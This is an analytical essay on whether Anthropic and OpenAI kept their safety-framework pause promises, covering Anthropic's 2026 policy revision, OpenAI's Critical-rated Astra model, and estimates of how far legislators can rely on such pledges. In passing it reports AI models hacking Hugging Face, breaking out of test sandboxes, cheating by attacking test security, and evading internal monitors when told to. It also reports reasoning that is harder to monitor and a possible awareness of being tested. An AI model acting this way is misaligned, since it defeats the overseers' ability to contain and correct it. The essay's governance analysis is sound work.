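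Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had never been bound, because it could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get the opposite impression. His main substantive objection was to the pause, perhaps years long, that the most demanding security standard might have required.

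### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's most useful testimony is that the old rule put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models had not crossed a threshold. Such pressure can lead even honest people to different conclusions from the same test results, because how sure they need to be depends on what they must do if they declare a threshold crossed. Suppose a company's leaders think that missing a real danger would be ten times as bad as spending a month on better filters. If declaring a threshold crossed means spending that month, they should declare it as soon as they think there is a 10% chance that it is true. If declaring it means a pause eight times as bad as that month, they will want to be 80% sure.

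On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic published a note that shows how much room there was for such pressure. The company had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

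Anthropic had also been cautious before, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needed them. But by the company's own account, the burden of those safeguards was reasonable, so it is unclear from this case what Anthropic would have decided if caution had meant stopping work for a year.

Removing the pause reduces the pressure. Giving the decision to someone with nothing to lose from a pause would also reduce it, but Anthropic's own executives still decide. Some pressure also remains, because a "highly capable" model can still trigger a delay or an outside review. Anthropic changed its definition of such a model twice within five months of adopting it. The changes may have been meant only to make the definition clearer, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that.

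### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka complains mostly about employees' private assurances that Anthropic could not back out, which Drake Thomas partly conceded had been too firm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, also promoted scaling policies publicly, in an October 2023 essay entitled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone calling for a pause must have some idea of what would allow work to resume, and should therefore press developers to write that condition into those policies. Hubinger was describing what he thought such policies could achieve, and did not guarantee that Anthropic would never change its own. Still, a campaigner who followed his advice would have pressed for company policies when they could have put that effort into legislation, which is the loss Habryka describes.

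Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that Anthropic was right to revise the policy and that it still broke a promise. These views are compatible. Someone who promises to attend a wedding but misses it to care for a sick child has done the right thing, but still owes the couple an apology and perhaps some help. Describing Anthropic's change as just an update to a living document leaves out this kind of obligation.

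Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, moved from a negative view of the revision to a more positive one, partly because they value candour about a company's constraints. Such candour is a good reason to prefer the new policy, but it doesn't help people who had already acted on the old one.

Anthropic's best defence is that the commitment always allowed for changes and the company followed its own procedure for making them. But a promise to pause unless the company first decides otherwise is worth little more to a listener than a stated intention. If Anthropic offered only that, its employees should not have used it to recruit people or reassure critics, and if it offered more, the right to revise doesn't excuse the change.

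The fairest judgment depends on who received the promise. A government with lawyers could read the amendment procedure and the footnote about rivals, so Anthropic weakened its promise to that government without breaking it. Anyone whom employees explicitly told that the company could not back out received a different promise, which was broken even if the employees had no authority to make it. Anthropic is less to blame for those assurances than the employees who gave them, but it benefited when the assurances helped it hire.

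### Whether Anthropic ever promised to stay behind the frontier

A separate dispute is about whether Anthropic ever promised not to push the frontier. Many people in AI safety once believed that it would match the best public models but not surpass them. They felt misled in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' models.

Some evidence supports their belief. In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Dario Amodei in late 2022 gave him the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones.

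However, no published policy contained such a commitment, and choosing not to publish research is different from agreeing not to release a leading product. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who heard that are unlikely to have expected the company to stay in second place.

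Amodei's recent account also fits badly with the belief. He writes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other companies works better when the company is at the front, and that for six years it has tried to balance this against the danger of accelerating the field. He adds that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This suggests that restraint was one consideration among several, which a sympathetic listener could have mistaken for a rule. Without a text, a date or an authorised speaker, outsiders can establish only that Anthropic once expressed some reluctance to lead and later became less reluctant.

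### The November 2026 statement

The weakened promise caused trouble for Anthropic when it sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

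*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February revision and its removal of unilateral commitments to pause. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible. This range of signers shows that the distrust isn't confined to one camp, but it also makes the signatures hard to interpret, because people who oppose all pauses presumably signed for reasons other than the loss of this commitment.

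According to the statement, Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. That is an unfair description of the February revision, which the company announced in a long post explaining what it was giving up. The word fits the broader escape clause of October 2024 much better.

Amodei came closest to a reply in his essay of 30 November, which defends the company's strategy and announces a delay. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A delay in training is the stronger measure, since a company can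 use an unreleased model internally.

Anthropic has therefore delayed its work voluntarily, nine months after dropping the promise that might have required it to. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These decisions are evidence that its leaders will make some sacrifices for safety, so the February revision should not be taken as proof that they never would.

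But six weeks is a small fraction of the pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Stopping may also have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company has not promised to stop again. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, but he also calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

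Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but notes that at other times it doesn't. He also considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate", however well they compare with other developers' standards. If he is right, Anthropic could keep every promise in its current policy and still not be safe to rely on.

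### Five tests for a revision

The dispute over Anthropic suggests some questions to ask about any promise that a developer rewrites before it falls due.

One test is whether the developer disclosed that it could change the promise. Anthropic did so in writing from the start, and said its board would approve changes. Its employees then talked as if Anthropic couldn't change the promise. A developer passes this test fully only if it mentions its power to revise the promise wherever it advertises the promise, as British bidders must do with the conditions of their undertakings.

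It also matters how much notice people get before the promise would have applied. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. The company's archive dates one of the new roadmap goals to 19 February, so Anthropic had settled at least part of the replacement five days before the public saw it. But no model had yet triggered a pause, which left outsiders some time to adjust. The change to the ASL-3 security standard left them less time, because the standard applied just over a week later. Neither change gave enough notice to a minister who needs a year to pass a law.

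A developer should also be able to point to something it could not have foreseen. Anthropic can fairly claim that it didn't expect its tests to be so inconclusive, and the political mood did change after 2023. But it says it recognised from the beginning that it might be unable to provide the most demanding safeguards alone. RAND reported in May 2024 how far out of reach the highest security standard was, and Anthropic renewed its pause commitment that October. If a developer can already see the circumstances in which it would back out, it should write them into the promise prominently enough that people know to rely on it less.

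The change gave Anthropic the freedom to keep working, though it did some damage to the company's reputation. It mainly hurt people who had relied on the old text when they took jobs, held back from legislation or campaigned for company policies, and they had no vote on the new text. When a developer gains by rewriting a promise and everyone who relied on it loses, outsiders should want stronger reasons for the change than they would if it also hurt the developer.

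Those losses are easier to excuse if the developer offers something in exchange. Risk Reports are worth having, and a regulator may learn more from them than from the pause commitment, but they are a poor substitute for that commitment to anyone who was counting on Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that it should not have to stop alone, so the natural replacement would be support for a law that makes every developer stop together.

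Amodei proposed something like this in a November essay. He called for legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had judged that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The essay's proposal is better than the draft bill, but it came nine months after Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment, and it will be worth little unless the company's lobbyists ask Congress for the same thing.

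## When a promise falls due: OpenAI's Critical threshold

Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment before any model triggered it, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it. OpenAI's equivalent promise fell due in the summer of 2026, when it concluded that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level at which it had said it would halt development. OpenAI held back some of its training for several weeks and released the model on 3 September. Whether it kept its word depends on which version of its safety framework readers apply and how they interpret a few phrases that neither version defines.

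### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the risk from a model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

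In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a second version. It dropped the two lower levels and stopped rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it now considered a flawed way to judge safeguards. The table compares the parts of the two versions that mattered for Astra.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical in cybersecurity | It can find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from a general goal | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out the same kind of attack |
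| When the duty begins | When a model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | When a model reaches Critical, though a forecast also calls for extra safeguards |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | "Halt" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
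| If a rival goes ahead | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards, as often as OpenAI's advisers decide | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

The newer definition is easier to meet, because a model no longer has to be able to break every kind of software. But OpenAI promised less about what would follow. In 2023 it promised to have safeguards in place by the time a model became Critical. In its example, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high", and an outside auditor confirms this before work resumes, if OpenAI can find a qualified one. The 2025 version contains no such example, and the halt it promises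 can begin after the model has become dangerous.

The exception for rivals was also new. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share evidence that it is.

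OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision brought "stronger requirements". An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly leaves out how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The critique was right about the Critical level in particular, since the 2025 version has pages of sample safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

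In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI names this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the 2025 definition of Critical. But in the rule on safeguards, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while the risk is too high, and mentions further development only as something it may approve when the risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Even so, a state that wanted to enforce the halt to development would first have to persuade a court that the promise in the Preparedness Framework formed part of the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

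### From July to September 2026

After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, several experts argued that the company had already crossed its own Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition but saw room for dispute, because it covers exploits "of all severity levels" and the models might not have shown that they could produce the most severe kind.

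Johnson's doubt affects only one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical. A model that plans and carries out a novel attack on a well-defended target is Critical whatever flaws it uses, so OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack wasn't novel or the target wasn't well defended. It made neither argument to Nolan. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI later said it had assessed its "previous models", including one of the two involved, as High. It didn't say whether that assessment covered the other, more capable model.

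On 7 August OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI was tightening security around Astra, monitoring every use of it as an agent, and pausing any internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also promised that government agencies and some AI safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

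OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Its largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and that work on customer products carried on.

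OpenAI also announced that day that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explained that the company's models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023.

OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had paused for two weeks after the July incident to make its training systems more secure. Its response to the finding about Astra was a narrower step on 7 August, which stopped only the work that fell short of the new requirements. A record keeper should enter the two actions separately, because the pause is easy to mistake for the halt OpenAI had promised, and the company would then get credit under its Critical promise for something it did for another reason.

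In the same post, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer running it, and had taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI had already restarted the large run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The larger runs it had paused were meant to train future versions of Astra, so this part of the delay mainly affected those versions.

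OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI at first gave only a group of testers access to those functions, and planned to extend access to more people working on defence.

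### Performance by the 2025 text

The April 2025 version of the framework applied throughout these events. *Path to Astra* still linked to that version on the day OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

The promise to halt fell due either on 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability, or on 1 September, when it confirmed that capability. The earlier date fits OpenAI's own practice better, because it wrote in its document for regulators that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. On the later date there was nothing left to halt, because OpenAI announced in the same post that the safeguards were ready. A developer that can choose when to make a designation official can wait until its safeguards are ready and so avoid halting. OpenAI's early disclosure is some evidence that it wasn't trying to do this.

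From 7 August, then, OpenAI should have halted "further development", but it halted only part of it. On 18 August some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new security requirements while other work waited. OpenAI broke its promise if "halt" covers all work that makes the model more capable, but kept it if each piece of work could resume once it met the new requirements.

The literal wording favours OpenAI, since the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards, and it listed many of them on 7 August. But the safeguards also had to meet "a Critical standard", and the framework contains no such standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the listed safeguards met it.

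It is equally hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about release, because the framework sets no figure for how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI wrote that it believed they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on additional filters and monitoring to catch those.

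OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. It argued that Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. That may be enough to make up for the harder monitoring, but someone outside the company might reasonably have weighed the same facts differently.

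OpenAI didn't invoke the exception for rivals in its announcements between 7 August and 3 September. Because the company must announce any use of the exception, outsiders can provisionally assume that it claimed to have met its full standard. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because competition was intense and the exception was available.

OpenAI didn't publish the expected update to its framework before Astra reached Critical. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only predicted the update, but the update would have been the natural place to define the missing standard.

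### Performance by the 2023 text

Someone who relied on OpenAI before April 2025 has a reason to ask how well the company followed the earlier version. The British ministers are an example, since the 2023 text was in force when they held off from legislating in February 2024.

It isn't clear that Astra would have been Critical under the older definition. OpenAI's stated reason for the designation was that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which is the condition it had loosened in 2025. That is much less than doing so "across all software projects". Astra might still have qualified by planning and carrying out novel attacks, a part of the definition that never changed, but the announcement didn't give this as the reason.

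If Astra was only "high" on the 2023 scale, OpenAI had no duty to stop developing it. If it was Critical, OpenAI was late, because it had promised to have safeguards in place by the time a model reached that level and was still introducing them on 7 August.

The 2023 version also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind from giving models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its safety report that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may realise it is being tested. So by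 OpenAI's own account, the evidence was encouraging but probably not dependable.

To release the model, OpenAI would have had to meet a stricter test by showing that safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". At the time, that meant roughly that the model could make skilled attackers faster but couldn't replace them. OpenAI had abolished that grade, so Astra has no such rating to look up. The 2023 text allowed the company to count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, and OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced functions in much this way. Whether that was enough depends on how easily an ordinary user could get around the restrictions.

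| Promise | By the 2025 text | By the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Stop developing a Critical model | Kept if work could resume piece by piece; broken if "halt" covered all development | Late if Astra was Critical; not yet due if it was only "high" |
| Release only with adequate safeguards | Kept in OpenAI's own judgement | Unknown |
| Obtain independent audits | Optional | Unknown |
| Make no exception for rivals | Not promised, but OpenAI invoked no exception | Kept |

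The verdicts differ because OpenAI changed both when the promise falls due and what it then requires. Under the looser definition the promise falls due sooner, but it also requires less, so it is easier to keep. The 2025 column is the one to use for checking whether OpenAI follows its current rules. Both columns are relevant to how far to trust a promise that OpenAI makes today about a model two or three years away, because by then OpenAI may have rewritten that promise too.

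### A costly delay that OpenAI supervised itself

The case for reading these events favourably is strong. OpenAI told the public about a dangerous capability the day after reaching its conclusion, before it was sure and before any law clearly required it to. It then accepted what it described as "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. It also designated its model as Critical when the definition was vague enough to argue for "High". OpenAI therefore resisted the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

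The sacrifice was small, though, compared with the pauses that worry safety researchers most. In the rule for predicting performance, C was a few weeks of delay on part of the company's work. OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, and it had its strongest model on the market by early September. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if its safeguards needed another year.

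The unfavourable reading is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards. Its leaders appoint the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without consulting them. The board can reverse those decisions, but no one outside the company had to agree that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders did attack the safeguards in tests, which helps OpenAI find weaknesses, but OpenAI still decides whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.

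The team that does this work may also no longer exist. In 2023 OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to run the tests and report to leaders every month. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, weeks before the finding about Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Critics can also object that, 11 days after its rule began to apply, OpenAI announced it would rewrite it. A company under a restriction has an obvious interest in loosening it. The objection has less force than it seems to, because OpenAI released Astra under the old text. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any major run of this kind of training, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework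 for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current safeguards on 18 November, but the rewritten Preparedness Framework had apparently still not appeared by early December.

Three months after releasing its first Critical model, OpenAI still seems to have no published standard for the second. The delay makes it harder for a rival or a minister to predict when OpenAI would next stop, because they have to work from the 2025 wording and what the company did in August, which support different answers.

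### What to write down beforehand

Most of the disagreement about Astra concerns questions that anyone could have asked OpenAI in April 2025, when the answers would have had no consequences for the company. Anyone relying on a conditional promise like this should ask such questions early and keep the replies.

The trigger needs the most care. OpenAI should illustrate "Critical" with sample cases that it agrees would count, such as a model that breaks into a named type of system without help. It should also say whether it must act when it can't rule out a capability or only after confirming one, and how many days it may take to decide. If OpenAI had done this, the experts who spoke to Nolan in July could have checked the incident against an agreed example.

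A promise to halt needs to specify what will stop and when it can resume. OpenAI could have said in advance whether it would stop all training of the model or only work done without adequate security, whether it could still train the model's successors, and what its safeguards would have to achieve before work resumed. It could also have named the person or organisation that would confirm the safeguards had achieved this, preferably one with access to the company's internal information.

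The developer's schedule is another useful record. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, but it didn't publish the original start date, so readers can't tell how long the hold delayed the run. The delay was several weeks if the run was due to start in July, but almost nothing if it was due in late August. A developer that doesn't want rivals to see its planned dates could share them in confidence with an evaluator, who could later publish the length of the delay.

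OpenAI has made the same promise for AI that improves itself, and that promise has apparently not fallen due. Under the 2025 text, a model is Critical in this area if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework doesn't define. A model also qualifies if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and does so "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI could develop about three new generations before meeting this second test and having to stop. A minister counting on the halt should ask OpenAI now whether it would wait that long, and file the answer with a copy of the current text.

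## Deciding how much to rely, and revising the estimate

A minister who has a record of the promise's wording and the developer's answers still has to decide whether to hold back a bill because of them. Rough numerical estimates help because they show which doubt matters most and because later events can prove them wrong.

### Three links in a chain

A pause commitment protects the public only if it is still in force when a dangerous model arrives, the developer recognises the danger, and the developer then stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that the minister puts these chances at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The chance that the developer pauses as promised is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about one in five, even though none of the three figures looks alarming alone.

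Each figure is the chance that a link holds if the earlier links have held. For instance, 0.6 is the chance that a developer stops if it has admitted that its model is dangerous and hasn't rewritten its commitment.

Even an exact condition can fail at the second link. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model Google said it ran on. A spokesperson first told Gallagher's organisation that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had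 carried out additional ones.

For the third link, Karnofsky's forecast in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was close to zero. He did not believe that such a policy would lead any leading company to pause significantly and unilaterally. Six months later, OpenAI paused some work and slowed its new model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A few weeks' delay to part of a company's work doesn't refute Karnofsky's forecast, but it suggests that the chance of a short pause is well above zero. A minister who needs a six-month pause should use a much lower figure than one who needs a month.

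A developer may also pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did in November 2026. If the minister thinks there is a 10% chance of this whenever the chain fails, that adds about 0.08 (0.79 × 0.1) and raises the total chance of a pause to 0.29.

### How long a pause pledge lasts

The record lets us estimate a rate only for the first link. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each weakened their first pause pledge, and on the longest estimates the four pledges had lasted a combined seven years. That gives a yearly rate of weakening, h, of 4/7, or 0.57. If the risk is constant, the chance that a pledge lasts at least t years is exp(−ht). For two years, that is exp(−1.14), or 32%.

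| Dating of the four pledges | Combined life | h | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest estimates | 84 months | 0.57 | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| Shortest estimates | 68 months | 0.71 | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| Shortest, with Anthropic's pledge ending in October 2024 | 52 months | 0.92 | 40% | 16% | 6% |

In the last row, Anthropic's broader escape clause counts as the first weakening. This is defensible because Williams and Freund say the clause made all the company's commitments conditional in principle.

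The minister's figure of 0.5 therefore suits a pledge due in about a year. For a model three years away, the top row gives 0.18, and the chance that the developer pauses as promised falls from 0.21 to 0.08.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Even if the four cases were independent, a standard 95% interval for h would run from about 0.16 to 1.25, so the chance of lasting two years could be anywhere from 73% to 8%. The true range is probably wider, because the four companies may all have given way to the same competitive pressure.

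The sample also overrepresents failure, because it includes only pledges that companies weakened. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did. If any of those frameworks contain pause pledges that have survived, including them would add years to the calculation without adding weakenings. If they added five years (an invented figure), h would fall to 4/12, and the chance of lasting two years would rise to 51%.

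The formula's assumption that the risk is constant is also doubtful. A company has little reason to rewrite a pledge about a distant danger, but much more reason once its models approach the threshold. So a pledge that has gone unchanged for three years while the danger was distant may be no safer in the fourth. For a pledge that must last two years, the minister could reasonably start with an estimate near 0.3, then raise it if changing the pledge requires an outsider's consent or lower it if the developer's models are already close to the threshold.

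### What conduct reveals about the developer

Whether a developer stops when it should depends partly on how much it cares about keeping its word, which outsiders can only infer from what it does. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied a similar problem, in which a monopolist faces a series of firms that decide, one after another, whether to enter its market. A weak monopolist loses money by fighting a new firm, while a strong one gains, and the firms can't tell which type they face. Kreps and Wilson showed that a weak monopolist will fight as if it were strong in all but perhaps the last few encounters, because giving in once would reveal its weakness to every later firm.

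In one of their examples, the newcomers start with a 10% belief that the monopolist is strong. Each would gain half a unit by entering unopposed and lose half a unit in a fight. With ten newcomers still to come, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so a fight would leave the newcomers' belief at 10%. With three to come, a weak monopolist would fight only a third of the time under the formula, so a fight would raise that belief to 25%.

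A developer that will need the public's trust for years likewise has reason to keep its promises, whatever its values, until keeping one would hurt it more than losing that trust.

A simpler version of the model is enough for most decisions. Suppose a developer is either committed, and gives great weight to keeping its word, or an opportunist, and keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so. The minister starts with a 0.5 chance that the developer is committed. After each piece of conduct, the new estimate is the committed type's share of the total probability of that conduct. If the developer keeps a costly promise, the invented figures below give 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.89.

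| Conduct | Chance if committed | Chance if an opportunist | Estimate moves from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap promise | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Keeps a costly promise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Breaks a costly promise | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With these figures, keeping twenty promises in a row that each required little sacrifice would raise the estimate only to 0.75, less than keeping a single promise that required a large sacrifice. Kreps and Wilson's newcomers treat one surrender as proof of weakness, but the table allows for a committed developer occasionally having a good reason to break its word.

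The hard part is judging how much a developer gave up by acting as it did. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 looks like a large sacrifice, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model. But Nolan reported that the shares rose, and critics had recently called the company unsafe, so an opportunist might also have delayed. If a committed developer had a 0.7 chance of delaying and an opportunist 0.4, the estimated probability that Anthropic is committed would rise from 0.5 to 0.64. Because no promise required the delay, it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

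Anthropic lost a contract by refusing to drop its limits on military use, so the refusal is stronger evidence. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this, but he sees more hope in a developer taking a stand now than in one saying it will take a stand later, as a pause commitment does. He says that if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant sacrifice, he will publicly admit he was wrong to expect it to press on. A six-week pause is probably too short to count, but one extended well beyond that might.

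Good evidence about character has a limited effect on the estimate for the whole chain. Suppose a committed developer would stop 80% of the time and an opportunist 10%. The minister's 0.6 for the third link then implies a 71% chance that the developer is committed. Raising that chance to 89% raises the third link to 0.72, but the chance of a pause as promised only goes from 0.21 to 0.25. Lowering the chance that the developer is committed to 18% reduces the chance of a pause as promised to 0.08. A committed developer would probably also be slower to rewrite its promise, so the true effect is somewhat larger. Still, the minister would do better to ask for a text that is harder to change than for more assurances of sincerity.

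### How sure is sure enough

Compared with using a safeguard, someone who relies on a promise alone saves the cost of the safeguard, S, if the developer keeps its word, and is worse off by H if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it does, relying on the promise alone is worthwhile only if p × S is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means p must exceed H/(H + S). If H is 4 and S is 1, p must exceed 0.8.

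The table applies this to three people, again with invented figures. For the pause, it uses the 0.29 that includes a voluntary one.

| Who relies | On what | H | S | Chance needed | Estimated chance | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | A pause | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | A standby power to order a pause |
| Prospective employee | A pause | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | Savings, and written conditions for leaving |
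| Business customer | Unchanged terms on keeping data | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | A contract that fixes the terms |

The legislator shouldn't rely on the pause, but doesn't have to pass a full law either. Suppose a broken promise would do 5 units of damage, and a full law would prevent all of it but impose a burden of 1. (H is 4, which is the damage minus the burden avoided by passing no law.) A standby power might impose a burden of 0.3 and leave 0.5 of damage if the developer went ahead. The average loss would then be 0.71 × 5, or about 3.6, if the legislator did nothing, 1 with the full law, and 0.3 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.7, with the standby power. The choice depends on officials being able to use the power in time, which they can't do without access to the models. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested a similar arrangement, in which new legislation would let a federal centre determine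 when a pause is warranted.

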